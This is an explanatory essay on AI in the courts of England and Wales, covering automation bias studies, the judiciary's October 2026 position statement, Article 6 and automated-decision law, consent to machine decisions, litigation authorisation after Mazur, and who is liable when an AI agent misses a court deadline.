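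Some of the clearest measurements of automation bias come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 breast scans, with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience made this effect much smaller, but even experts did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

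A trial with real court cases gave a less alarming result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studied about 1,900 bail cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where chance determined whether the judge saw an algorithm's risk score and its recommendation on whether to require cash bail. Seeing them did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions, but the recommendations alone generally did worse than the judge, so the judge did not simply adopt them.

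But the risk score came from a simple formula, and a judge who has dealt with hundreds of bail cases may find a number easy to ignore. A well-written draft that cites the right statute and mentions the tenant by name could be much harder to resist. Neither the bail trial nor a study of breast scans can show whether it is.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, the closest experiment on legal writing, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) gave 127 law students six realistic tasks and varied whether they worked with AI. Both tools tested generally made the students faster and improved the quality of some of their work. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model, also handed in more invented material, while those who used Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, handed in about as much as students working without AI. The o1-preview users could have removed the false material but sometimes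 didn't. The students were less experienced than judges, and the models are now old, but the study suggests that people can benefit from AI and miss its errors in the same piece of work.

If these results carry over to the courts, experienced judges will catch many mistakes that look wrong on the page, but fewer that can be found only by checking the file. The mistake in the eviction draft is of the second kind, because to find it the judge would have to doubt a sensible paragraph about rent arrears enough to search 300 pages for a reason to reject it.

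### The judges' rules of October 2026

Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 9 October 2026. It guides senior judges in their work with HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice on adopting AI, and sits alongside the more practical guidance for individual judges. Scottish Legal News and Rose describe its main rules:

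- AI must not determine the outcome of a case, or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion.
- The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it.
- Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, have business-grade data protection and have no access to the web.
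- A steering group, chaired by the lead AI judge, must assess the legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before a new product or use goes ahead. It also gives people a route for raising concerns.
- The Judicial College, which trains judges, will provide sessions, guidance and recorded materials on AI.

These rules clearly allow a judge to use a summary and forbid her to let the AI decide the eviction, but they are less clear about the AI draft. A judge who has already decided and wants help with the wording has not let the AI displace her reasoning, but one who starts from the AI's conclusion probably has. Both could truthfully report that they had reviewed, verified and approved the text.

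"Verified" is also a demanding standard. To verify that a summary has left out nothing important, the judge would have to read all 300 pages, and then she wouldn't need the summary. If she checks only the passages she relies on, she saves time but can miss what is on page 212. The judiciary seems aware of this, because its pilots tested how much human checking the tools need for summaries, transcripts, redaction, chronologies, document analysis, plain-language writing and administrative tasks. Neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News gives any figures from the pilots. A figure for how long a proper check takes would be especially useful, because it would show which uses save judges time.

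Disabling a tool's web access reduces the risk that confidential material leaks out, but the tool then can't check whether a case exists unless it has a built-in legal database.

Under the NCSC's *Principles and Practices for AI in State Courts* (2025), high-risk uses of AI in American state courts need a human "in the loop", while minimal-risk uses need only a human "on the loop", who monitors the process and its results. This is more realistic than checking every output in the same way, but assigning risk levels is as hard as deciding which cases are routine.

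The position statement can also do little about the informal use of AI by judges that the Nuffield Foundation found. A judge who pastes a legal question into a chatbot at home leaves no trace of it in the judgment. Vos thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that some judges will be tempted to go beyond the guidance.

### Article 6 and the law on automated decisions

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people the right to a fair hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It covers criminal charges and disputes about civil rights and obligations, and the Human Rights Act 1998 gives it effect in UK law. Independence means freedom from pressure by the parties, the government or anyone else. Impartiality means that the tribunal isn't biased and gives a fair-minded observer no good reason to think it is.

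Vos believes an AI system can probably never be such a tribunal, though he acknowledges that others disagree. Independence is perhaps the biggest practical obstacle. Ministers can't sack a judge for ruling against them, but if the Ministry of Justice rented a model from a company, the ministry or the company might be able to change how it decided cases. The government is also the opponent in every benefits appeal. Parliament could establish the tribunal by statute and create an independent body to control the model. The remaining objection would then be that the word "tribunal" implies human beings, which is narrower and harder to prove.

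UK data protection law used to give people a general right not to face a significant decision based solely on automated processing, with exceptions that included explicit consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this with a more permissive rule, in force since February 2026. Organisations may now automate most such decisions if they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Vos quoted the older wording, which still applies in the European Union, in his August lecture.

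A stricter rule covers decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. These decisions generally need the person's explicit consent, or a basis in law or contract together with a substantial public interest. Oddly, the stricter rule would apply if software took into account the debtor's statement on her court form that she had been in hospital, but might not if the software ignored it.

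Under the 2025 Act, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision relied on profiling (the automated assessment of someone's characteristics) and lets ministers make regulations on the subject. Under European regulators' guidance on the old rule, a reviewer needed the authority and competence to change the decision and had to consider all the relevant data. By that standard, a judge who reads the eviction file and uses an AI draft is meaningfully involved, but one who approves 1,000 recommendations in a day is not, because they haven't considered the data.

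These rules protect litigants less well than they protect, say, a bank's customers. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, cannot supervise a court acting in its judicial capacity, and judges are exempt from several of the usual duties, including some to tell people how their data is used. A tenant who suspected that software had decided her case would do better to appeal and rely on Article 6. The Commissioner can supervise HMCTS when it is doing administrative work, so a task taken from the judge by being called administrative comes under the Commissioner's supervision. The rules also protect only individuals, so the self-employed joiner chasing an invoice could use them, but a café run by a limited company could not.

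People can use either set of rights only if they know there is something to challenge. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded in September that people are often unaware that AI is affecting their rights, and called the law in this area "patchy and confused". The tenant would have no reason to question the summary if nobody told her the judge had used it.

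### Vos's case for consent

Vos does not think that machines will never decide cases. He expects people to trust them once they prove at least as reliable as judges, perhaps starting with largely mathematical questions such as the damages for an injury or the value of shares. His argument is about who may choose a machine:

1. People have a deeply entrenched right to a human decision in criminal, civil, family and administrative cases.
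2. Article 6 points the same way, because an AI system is probably not an independent and impartial tribunal.
3. Only legislation could take this right away from people who want to keep it.
4. The parties to a dispute may choose to give it up.
5. A machine should therefore decide a case only if the parties have freely given their fully informed consent.

The first three steps are good reasons why courts can't impose machine-made judgments now, but weaker reasons why Parliament shouldn't allow them, because an old and entrenched right can still have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. Vos also argues that people take days or months to accept a decision that a machine reaches in seconds, and that they need trained humans to explain it to them. This is more relevant to what Parliament should allow, but it supports having a person explain the decision, not necessarily having a person make it.

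The argument also depends on a clear line between a machine that decides and one that assists, which Vos calls the problem he finds most difficult. If a judge's hurried approval is enough to make a machine's decision count as assisted, a court could avoid asking for consent by hiring someone to click "approve". To prevent this, the consent rule would have to cover the judge with 1,000 recommendations as well as a system with no judge.

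### Consent in arbitration and in the small print

The consent rule is easiest to apply in arbitration, which already rests on agreement. Vos describes an AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of dispute resolution, announced in December 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone and fall below a limit that Vos puts at either $25,000 or $50,000. The AI evaluates the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator then tests the reasoning and evaluates the decision.

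Vos sees no reason in principle why competent commercial parties shouldn't agree to this. But the service is a poor test of decisions made by machine alone, because it includes a human arbitrator. An arbitrator who reads the invoices and photographs before looking at the award is doing something close to editing a draft, while one who reads only the award is closer to approving an outcome. A very low fee would make the second more likely, because it wouldn't cover many hours of reading.

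The Arbitration Act 1996 describes an arbitrator's authority as personal and as ending on the arbitrator's death, so Parliament evidently had a human arbitrator in mind. Vos also notes that a losing party might challenge an AI award on public policy grounds, here or in another country where the winner tried to enforce it. That risk makes the speed of AI arbitration less attractive, because the parties could spend a year disputing an award that took ten minutes to produce.

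Even between businesses, a party can consent to arbitration with little choice or knowledge. A bricklayer who signs a main contractor's standard form has agreed to its arbitration clause, but he may have had no chance to negotiate it. He is also likely to know less about the AI arbitrator than a contractor that has used it 50 times.

A consumer is in an even weaker position. Suppose a woman buys a £900 sofa online, and clause 34 of the terms sends every dispute to "automated resolution". She ticks the box without reading the terms, as most people would. When a leg breaks, the system decides in two minutes that she misused the sofa. She agreed before there was any dispute, without knowing how the system worked, and her only alternative was to buy a different sofa. On any ordinary reading, that is not the "freely and fully informed consent" that Vos requires.

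The law already protects her to some extent. If clause 34 is an arbitration agreement, it is automatically unfair, and so doesn't bind her, for claims up to £5,000. If the retailer words it as something other than arbitration, a court can still ask whether the term is unfair under consumer law. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in 2018 to Claudia Pechstein, a speed skater who had to accept arbitration to compete professionally. The court held that she hadn't accepted it freely, so the arbitration had to meet the standards of Article 6.

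Consent would mean more if the retailer asked for it after the leg broke, told her how often the system got such cases wrong and offered a human decision on the same terms. But equal terms are hard to provide. If the machine takes two minutes and the county court takes a year, a person who needs the £900 this month has little choice. A government could increase the use of machines by letting the courts get slower, without removing the right to a judge.

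Requiring both parties to consent protects the joiner with the unpaid invoice from a bad automated decision. But it also lets a debtor who benefits from delay, such as the café, refuse a good one and keep the money for another year.

Lord Sales, the deputy president of the Supreme Court, has suggested a way around this. Hilborne (2026) reports in *Sales* that Lord Sales agrees people may waive their Article 6 rights if they do so voluntarily and with proper information. But he also thinks AI might make the first decision in some fields, subject to review by a human court. His examples are regulation, planning, welfare and low-value civil disputes, and he regards serious criminal cases as very different. The European Court of Human Rights already accepts specialist administrative decision-makers where courts supervise them properly.

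This model would work only if people who received wrong decisions asked for a review. If AI decided 10,000 small claims and got 3% wrong, 300 people would receive wrong decisions. If one in five of them asked for a review, 240 wrong decisions would stand. As with the triage of debt cases, the remaining errors would mostly affect the people least able to object.

### Whether people will choose machines

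Buckland expects people to consent readily. Asked whether growing familiarity with AI will lead more people to accept automated decisions in justice, he answers "a resounding yes". He assumes that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across all mental tasks, will arrive within a decade.

Some behaviour supports Vos, who says that eBay handles 60 million disputes a year and resolves 90% of them without human intervention. But some of those disputes may have ended because the buyer and seller settled, and a buyer who loses on eBay can still go to court. That people accept a machine's view on a £30 pair of trainers is also weak evidence of how they would feel about one deciding where their children live. The Legal Services Board's research found that the public wanted human oversight of AI legal tools "at all times", which fits poorly with a resounding yes. But people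 may say one thing to a researcher and do another when faced with an eleven-month wait for a court hearing, so neither piece of evidence is conclusive.

Buckland would have defendants opt in at first, after hearing the benefits and limits of each route, and would let them appeal to a human judge. He also wants judges to review a random sample of the AI's decisions, even when nobody appeals. This is a good idea if the judges decide the sampled cases before they see the AI's answer. Otherwise that answer could anchor their judgment, which is the problem the review is meant to detect. Buckland hopes to learn from comparing AI-decided cases with human-decided ones, but people who choose the AI may have simpler cases, which would make it look better than it is.

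Susskind disputes the idea that a human needs to be involved. Rose reports that in the new edition of his book *The Future of Law*, Susskind argues that lawyers who ask how a machine could exercise judgement are confusing process with outcome. He says machines manage uncertainty without the judgement humans use, so asking whether they have it is like asking whether submarines can swim. He expects AI systems to be reliable for most practical purposes by the early 2030s, when keeping a human in the loop would be more likely to make the results worse.

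The last claim has some experimental support. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, a human working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good advice as well as bad. So if AI becomes clearly better than judges at some task, a duty to review every output could add errors.

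Susskind's argument is much stronger for some legal questions than for others. Researchers can check a prediction about whether a debtor will pay against what happens, and so measure whether a judge improves it. No later event will show whether it was reasonable to evict a tenant. Researchers could compare the AI's answer with those of a panel of experienced judges, but human judgement would then be the standard. Susskind accepts that criminal law might be different, because society may value human involvement there for its own sake. A parent who loses contact with a child might reasonably feel the same about the family court, although Susskind expects AI to administer family law as well.

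### Training people to check the machines

Lord Sales worries that the people who are supposed to check AI will lose the ability to do it. He told a conference in November 2026 that junior lawyers learn by reading 50 cases and gradually seeing which ones matter, and by making bad points and finding out why they are bad. AI is taking over that work. Judges who stop researching, analysing and writing for themselves will lose their critical faculties too. The courts could end up insisting that a human check every AI-generated judgment while "progressively eliminating the training" that makes such a check possible.

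UK judges also see over-reliance on AI as a threat to the development of junior judges' skills, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of a 2025 study by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen. That study recorded opinions, but there is some direct evidence of skill loss among doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The share that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% within months. The study was observational, so other changes at the same time may explain the drop.

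As a remedy, Sales proposes that some lawyers research, analyse, draft and reason without AI in protected parts of their training. He expects the profession to need fewer people overall, with much heavier investment in an "expert cadre" who can question what the AI produces. The same might apply to judges.

The radiology experiment partly supports this proposal. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to be right, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Training without AI would produce better checkers, but courts would still need to give them time and show them the evidence before the suggested answer.

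If Susskind is right about the early 2030s, much of this training could be wasted, because lawyers who start in 2027 would finish just as their supervision of the machines stopped being useful. But somebody has to establish that the machines are good enough to work unsupervised, and for questions such as whether an eviction is reasonable, that requires people who can form a view without a machine's help. Testing the machines would require far fewer of these people than checking every case.

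Paying for them is a harder problem. A firm that spends three years training a solicitor to work without AI bears the cost of the slower work, and a competitor can then hire her for a slightly higher salary. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave the training to others. The judiciary has even less control over training, because it recruits most judges from practice in mid-career, after firms and barristers' chambers have trained them.

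## Who answers when an agent makes a mistake

Suppose a company fits a woman's kitchen badly, and fixing it will cost her £6,000. She has six years to sue for breach of contract. The fitters finished on 3 June, but an AI agent counts the six years from their last invoice, sent on 24 June. It files her claim on 20 June six years later, 17 days late. The company points this out, and she loses because the court has no general power to extend this time limit.

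Different people may be responsible for a mistake like this in different senses. A developer might have caused it by giving the agent poor instructions about dates. If a solicitor was using the agent, she would be professionally accountable, meaning that the SRA could make her explain the mistake and punish her for it. Her firm would probably be legally liable, meaning that it would have to pay compensation. Nobody could correct the mistake itself, because the claim would still be too late.

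In its October report, the Law Society argues that legal regulators regulate people, not technology, so responsibility is spread among the developers who build an agent, the organisations that buy it, the courts that use it and the suppliers of its data. Any of them can help to cause a mistake, but it doesn't follow that they share accountability for it. A solicitor who relies on a bad agent answers for the whole result, just as she would if she relied on an out-of-date textbook. The Law Society's argument is stronger when no solicitor is involved.

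### Work that only authorised people may do

The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities for people who are authorised or exempt: arguing a case in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain property documents, probate work, notarial work and administering oaths. Anyone else who carries out one of them commits an offence and can be jailed for up to two years. Legal advice isn't on the list, so any company may sell a chatbot that tells the woman when her six years run out.

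A dispute over a law firm's bill led the courts to decide who may conduct litigation, which includes starting a court claim. The firm, Charles Russell Speechlys, used a second firm to claim more than £50,000 in unpaid fees from two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. The second firm's head of commercial litigation had no practising certificate, and Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves, objected. In 2025 the High Court held that an unauthorised employee could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it, even under supervision.

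The Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 31 March 2026 in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives*. Birss, who gave the main judgment, read "conduct of litigation" as the tasks themselves, and "carry on" as directing, controlling and being responsible for them. An unauthorised person may therefore do any of the tasks on a solicitor's behalf if the solicitor keeps responsibility and supervises properly. Some work needs approval in advance. For routine work, regular meetings and checking a sample may be enough.

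The Law Society at first argued that a solicitor must approve the documents before every claim, even if the time limit was about to expire and nobody could reach the solicitor. It later accepted the SRA's proposed exception for simple cases under rigorous controls. The court held that the Act required less prior approval than either body wanted.

Mazur's case concerned a human employee. It would be odd if a solicitor could delegate a task to an unqualified clerk but not to software, since the offence applies only to persons. But the court left the details of supervision to the regulators, so the SRA could still require closer checks on agents than on clerks.

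There would be good reasons to do so. If an agent gets the deadline wrong in one file in 200, a solicitor who checks 20 random files a month has about a 10% chance of finding a mistake in any given month, and about a 70% chance over a year:

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.10
1 − 0.995²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.70

The sums would be the same for a clerk, but an agent can handle far more files in that year. The firm could avoid the problem with deadlines by having fixed-rule software check every date, though somebody would still have to give the software the right starting point.

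An article in the Law Gazette takes a stricter view than the appeal judges. It argues from the cases on invented citations that a lawyer must verify AI output as well as supervise the process. That is right when a document cites a precedent for a judge to rely on, but requiring it for every standard form in every undisputed debt claim would bring back much of the prior approval that the court rejected.

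### Software acting for someone without a solicitor

A litigant in person is exempt from the ban only for their own case and cannot pass that right to an unauthorised third party. In *Ndole Assets v Designer M&E Services* (2018), the Court of Appeal considered a consultancy that had served a claim form for a company with no solicitor. The court did not want to criminalise a postal worker who delivered a claim form, but it also saw that the ban would be worthless if anyone could help simply by acting as the litigant's agent. It therefore asked whether the helper had done something mechanical or had assumed responsibility for the task, which is a question of fact and degree.

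This test is hard to apply to an AI agent. The company that runs the agent can commit an offence, though the software itself cannot. If the agent chooses the defendant, works out the deadline and submits the claim, it does much more than a postal worker. The company would argue that the woman is conducting her own case with a tool, like a word processor, and that its terms make her solely responsible.

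The terms alone probably wouldn't settle the matter, because the judges in *Ndole* put substance before form. An app sold with the promise "we'll handle your claim" looks more like the consultancy, while a general-purpose agent that will fill in any online form looks more like a word processor. Both could produce the same late claim for the woman with the kitchen, but only the company selling the app would be at much risk of prosecution.

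The test also inadvertently gives companies a reason to offer their customers less protection, because a company is more likely to stay outside the rules if it takes no responsibility for its customers' cases.

Much of an agent's work would fall outside the ban. In Mazur's case, Birss listed seven activities that are unlikely to count as conducting litigation, including work before a claim starts, legal advice, letters to the other side, gathering evidence and signing a statement of truth. The joiner's agent could therefore read the contract, demand the £4,000 and negotiate with the café without anyone's authorisation. The ban most clearly covers submitting the claim to the court. The Law Society supplied the list and nobody in the case disputed it, so a later court that heard argument on both sides might shorten it.

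### The two technology-only firms

Garfield AI is an example of an AI service that operates within the rules. The SRA authorised it in 2025 on the basis that named solicitors would answer for the system's work. The client approves each step, and a solicitor checks each document before it goes out. At first the founder, Philip Young, did the checking himself, and he said he would recruit more solicitors if there were too many documents for him to read.

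Before the appeal in Mazur's case, Young argued that the High Court's ruling didn't affect Garfield because software is not a "person" under the Act, as reported in Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*. On its own, this argument is too broad, because any unauthorised company could use it. His better point was that a qualified solicitor oversees every case. After the appeal, that solicitor might be able to check only a sample of routine documents, if the SRA agreed.

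Young estimated that letters before action resolve 70% to 80% of debts without a court claim. He put defended claims, which take the most checking, at 2% to 5% of cases. One solicitor can supervise a lot of this work, mainly because most debtors pay or never reply. The same arrangement would be much harder for contested employment claims.

A Channel 4 programme had Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepare a claim for a builder owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours, which would have cost the builder £1,080 including VAT. Garfield took less than ten minutes and charged £120. The trainee's supervisor, who didn't know who had drafted which documents, preferred the trainee's because they contained more information. She thought a judge would have to ask "quite a few questions" about Garfield's. The builder said he would still choose Garfield, which is understandable because the £960 saving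 is about a fifth of what he was owed. A single televised test is weak evidence of the usual quality of either's work.

The difference in price also matters to ordinary firms that use agents, because a solicitor who charges by the hour has to decide what to charge for ten minutes of work by an agent. In October 2026 the Law Society issued guidance for solicitors on client consent and billing. Asking for consent lets a client keep her papers away from an AI system, but it does little to change who answers for a mistake. A client who agrees to the use of an agent hasn't agreed to careless work, and under the Consumer Rights Act 2015 a firm cannot exclude its duty to a consumer to use reasonable care and skill.

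Raj Panasar, who founded the second technology-only firm that the SRA authorised, warned in October that law firms' use of generative AI endangers the whole sector, according to Legal Futures' *Generative AI a “systemic risk” to legal sector* (2026). His firm offers an alternative to those firms, so he has an interest in the comparison, but the risk is plausible. Many firms rent their AI from the same few developers, so one flawed update could make hundreds of them miscount the same kind of deadline in the same week, whereas a careless clerk would affect only one firm.

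### The taskforce's statement on AI harms

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by Vos, published a statement in July 2026 on who is liable when AI causes harm. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It covers unintended harm, and only claims between private parties. It doesn't deal with crime or professional discipline. The statement doesn't bind judges, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive.

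AI has no legal personality in English law, so an agent cannot own money, hold insurance or be a defendant. An employer is normally liable for an employee's negligence even if the employer did nothing wrong. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that this rule, called vicarious liability, requires a second legal person who committed the wrong. The firm is therefore automatically liable if a clerk carelessly miscounts the six years, but if an agent does so, the client needs another legal basis for a claim.

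Contract law is usually the simplest way to decide who is liable. The taskforce thought that AI "poses no special difficulty" here, because the court asks what the seller promised and whether the buyer got it. If a firm agrees to bring a claim with reasonable care and skill but files it 17 days late, it will struggle to show that it kept its promise, whether a person or an AI agent calculated the deadline.

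Negligence can apply where there is no contract. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and broke it, and that this caused their loss. When the loss is purely financial, courts usually also look for a sign that the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant. That makes it hard to sue a developer whose model the claimant used only through somebody else's app.

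Some duties are stricter because the law doesn't allow anyone to pass them on. The taskforce's examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. An organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm done by AI, even if it took care in deciding to use the AI. It is uncertain whether a solicitor's duty to meet a deadline also falls into this category, but clients have a contract, so they seldom need to argue that it does.

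Lawyers have drawn different lessons about developers from the statement. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* emphasises that the more a system does without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does autonomously. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* emphasises that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. The two points are compatible. A company that sells an agent for bringing court claims can easily foresee a missed deadline, while a company whose model also writes recipes and software can more plausibly argue that it could not. That argument weakens as general-purpose agents are marketed for handling people's affairs.

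The taskforce also warned professionals that they could be liable for not using AI when a competent colleague would have. For example, a solicitor who keeps deadlines in a paper diary may one day have to justify not using AI to track them.

### Proving what went wrong

The Law Society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery, responded to the January draft of the statement by calling for an easier way to prove what caused a harm and who must pay, the Law Gazette reported. The taskforce had accepted that AI's opaque workings might make causation hard to prove, but it considered the difficulties no more severe than in other fields, such as medicine.

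The final version added a principle that may help some claimants. A claimant must normally prove that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's breach. But where several parties each broke a duty and together caused a single harm, it may be enough to prove that one party's breach materially contributed to it. Courts already take this approach in industrial disease cases, and the taskforce saw no reason in principle why they could not do the same for AI.

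This only partly answers Jeffery. Suppose the developer of the woman's agent gave it a bad rule about invoices, and the company that sold it to her switched off a warning to check the date. She would still have to show that each had broken a duty to her before the principle could help. To show that, she would need the agent's instructions and its record of the case, which the companies hold. The European Commission once proposed a directive that would have let courts presume the causal link in some AI cases, but later dropped it. Requiring companies to keep the records and hand them over would be a smaller change, and would probably be enough for a missed deadline, since the wrong date would be obvious.

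The Law Society welcomed the final statement in July but saw two remaining gaps. Dixon told Solicitors Journal (*AI liability clarified but gaps remain*) that it was still unclear how product liability law applies to standalone software, and what happens when AI causes harm but nobody was negligent. The first gap matters more for a faulty medical device than for a legal case, because the present law on defective products covers injury and damage to private property but not lost money. Extending that law to software would not help the woman with the kitchen unless Parliament also made it cover lost money.

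### One missed deadline in three settings

The woman's position depends heavily on whose agent made the mistake:

| | Solicitor's firm | Consumer app | Court's own system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom she can sue | The firm | The company that sold her the app, and with difficulty the model's developer | Probably nobody |
| Whom a professional regulator can discipline | The solicitor, her managers and the firm | Nobody, unless the company is authorised | Nobody, though HMCTS can discipline its staff |
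| What she must prove | Careless service and a lost claim of some value | A broken promise about the app, and the same loss | That the court received her form and fee in time |
| What she can get | Compensation, backed by insurance | Compensation, if the company can pay | Her original claim |

In the first setting, a solicitor takes her case and the firm's agent files it late. The firm has to compensate her for the chance she lost. If she had a 70% chance of winning the full £6,000, a court might award her £4,200:

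£6,000 × 0.70 = £4,200

She could also complain to the Legal Ombudsman, which is free to use, can award compensation for poor service and doesn't require proof of negligence. The firm must carry insurance, so she should receive the money even if the firm has since closed.

Discipline is a separate matter. A single honest mistake about a date would rarely justify it, but letting an agent run hundreds of files with no checks might. Managers risk discipline as well as the solicitor on the file. CMS's *Artificial intelligence in litigation practice post Ayinde and Mazur* concludes from the 2025 judgment on invented citations that partners must make sure everyone who provides legal services understands their duties when using AI. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI doesn't replace professional duty*, Jeffery drew a similar lesson from the same judgment, that lawyers are ultimately responsible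 for their advice, whatever tools they use.

Legal Futures' opinion article *AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer’s duty* (2026) discusses what happens when lawyers stay personally responsible for judgements they may no longer have reasoned through. This matters less to the client than to the solicitor, because the client gets the same £4,200 however much thinking the solicitor did. The solicitor could lose her career over a decision she never really made, which seems harsh but gives her a strong reason to check the date.

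In the second setting, the woman pays a monthly subscription for an app whose agent files the claim. The result may depend on how the court classifies what she bought. If it is a service, she must show that the company failed to use reasonable care and skill, and a fair term might limit her compensation to the price she paid. If it is digital content, it must be of satisfactory quality and fit for its purpose, however careful the company was, and the company cannot limit that liability. An agent that advises her, plans the case and acts for her has features of both. The classification could determine whether she recovers £4,200 or only a few months' subscription.

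The company might also blame her. In the taskforce's example, a court would probably reduce the damages of someone who follows an AI's driving route despite knowing of hazards that another route would avoid. She could likewise lose part of her compensation if the app had told her to confirm when the fitters finished and she had ignored it. But someone who had never heard of the six-year limit could hardly have noticed that the agent had counted from the wrong day.

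The Legal Ombudsman does not take complaints about unauthorised apps, and their providers do not have to carry insurance. A user can bring a small claim herself, but a foreign company with no assets in the country could ignore the judgment.

In the third setting, she submits the form and the fee on 2 June, but an HMCTS agent puts them in the wrong queue and the court doesn't issue the claim until 20 June. HMCTS has no such agent today, but ordinary backlogs cause the same delay, and the rules already allow for it by applying the time limit to the day the court office received the claim form. She is therefore in time and can continue her claim against the kitchen company. This is the best outcome of the three, and she doesn't have to show that anyone was at fault.

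She would have difficulty proving the date if the only record were in the system that made the mistake, so she should keep the confirmation email. She would also have a harder time if the agent had rejected the form as incomplete, because she would then have to persuade a judge that the form had been good enough.

If the delay cost her money, she would be unlikely to succeed if she sued. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 protects the government from claims over the way people carry out judicial functions or judicial process. Where that protection does not apply, the government is liable for wrongs committed by its staff and legal agents. Software cannot commit a wrong, so she would have to find an official who had been careless in choosing or supervising the system. More realistically, she could complain to HMCTS and then, through her MP, to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who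 can recommend compensation but cannot order it.

### Insurers and the pace of adoption

The October report suggests that unclear liability will put off insurers and slow the adoption of agents. Lockton, a broker that arranges cover for solicitors, sees a new kind of risk in agents. Its *Artificial Intelligence in focus* points out that a lawyer can review a drafting tool's work before using it, whereas an agent may deal with documents, people and other systems before anyone has considered each step. Insurers would therefore have reason to ask more questions about supervision even if the law on liability were clear.

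For solicitors, liability is already fairly clear, because the firm pays. The SRA sets minimum terms for the insurance that firms must buy, and insurers can't simply add an AI exclusion to that cover, though they can charge more or decline to insure a firm. It is still unclear whether an insurer that has paid the woman £4,200 can recover any of it from the agent's developer, whose contract with the firm may cap the amount. This uncertainty may raise premiums but is unlikely to stop insurers from offering cover.

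The systemic risk Panasar describes is a better reason for insurers to worry. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance of a £100,000 claim this year. If the firms' mistakes are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims, costing around £1 million in total. Now suppose all the firms use the same agent, and there is a 1% chance that it fails everywhere at once. The average cost is still £1 million a year, but if the agent fails, the insurer owes £100 million in a single year. It would need far more money in reserve, or a limit on how many customers may rely on one supplier. Clearer liability wouldn't solve this, and might make it more certain that the insurer has to pay the full £100 million.

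Unclear liability could slow the adoption of agents in regulated firms, where clients are best protected, while doing little to slow it among people who have no solicitor. A law firm that has to pay for its agent's mistakes will want evidence that the agent works, and may wait until its insurer is satisfied. An app company that expects to pay for very few mistakes has less reason to wait.

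## Whether the safeguards are being outpaced

A law firm that waits for its insurer's approval and an app company that doesn't are also subject to different rules. The claim that agents are outpacing "the safeguards" could therefore be true of one and false of the other. A safeguard (a rule, duty, check or remedy against error or injustice) can fall behind a technology in three ways:

- No rule covers the conduct. For example, nothing specifically requires a company that sells a legal agent to record why the agent sued one defendant and not another.
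- A rule exists but doesn't reach the person or company involved. A solicitor must tell the court about a case that helps the other side, but the company that sold a litigant in person her agent has no such duty.
- A rule reaches them, but nobody checks or enforces it. A solicitor must make sure that the cases she cites exist, but she may get away with inventing one if neither the judge nor her opponent looks it up.

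The remedies differ too. A new rule does not help a court that cannot enforce its existing rules, and it gives staff one more thing to check.

"Outpacing" also implies a change over time. Long before ChatGPT, litigants in person made legal errors and were not bound by solicitors' duties. Agents could make this old gap in the safeguards matter more by greatly increasing the number of cases it affects, but the gap alone doesn't show that technology has outpaced the law.

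### Court documents in December 2026

Most recent work on safeguards concerns documents submitted to courts. The judiciary first issued guidance on AI in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, and issued the current version in October 2025. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) quotes the guidance on lawyers and litigants. Lawyers are responsible for whatever they submit and don't normally need to mention AI if they have used it responsibly. If a litigant in person seems to have used a chatbot, the judge should ask what checks they made and tell them they are responsible for what they submit.

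Sue Prince, a professor who sat on the council's working group on AI, calls the point about responsibility "challenging". In *AI and the evolving risks to justice*, she notes that people with little experience of law turn to chatbots because they find the legal system opaque and intimidating. Telling them they are responsible does not enable them to check a citation.

The guidance also works only if a judge reads the document. If the café never replies to the joiner's claim, no judge reads it, so nobody questions the joiner.

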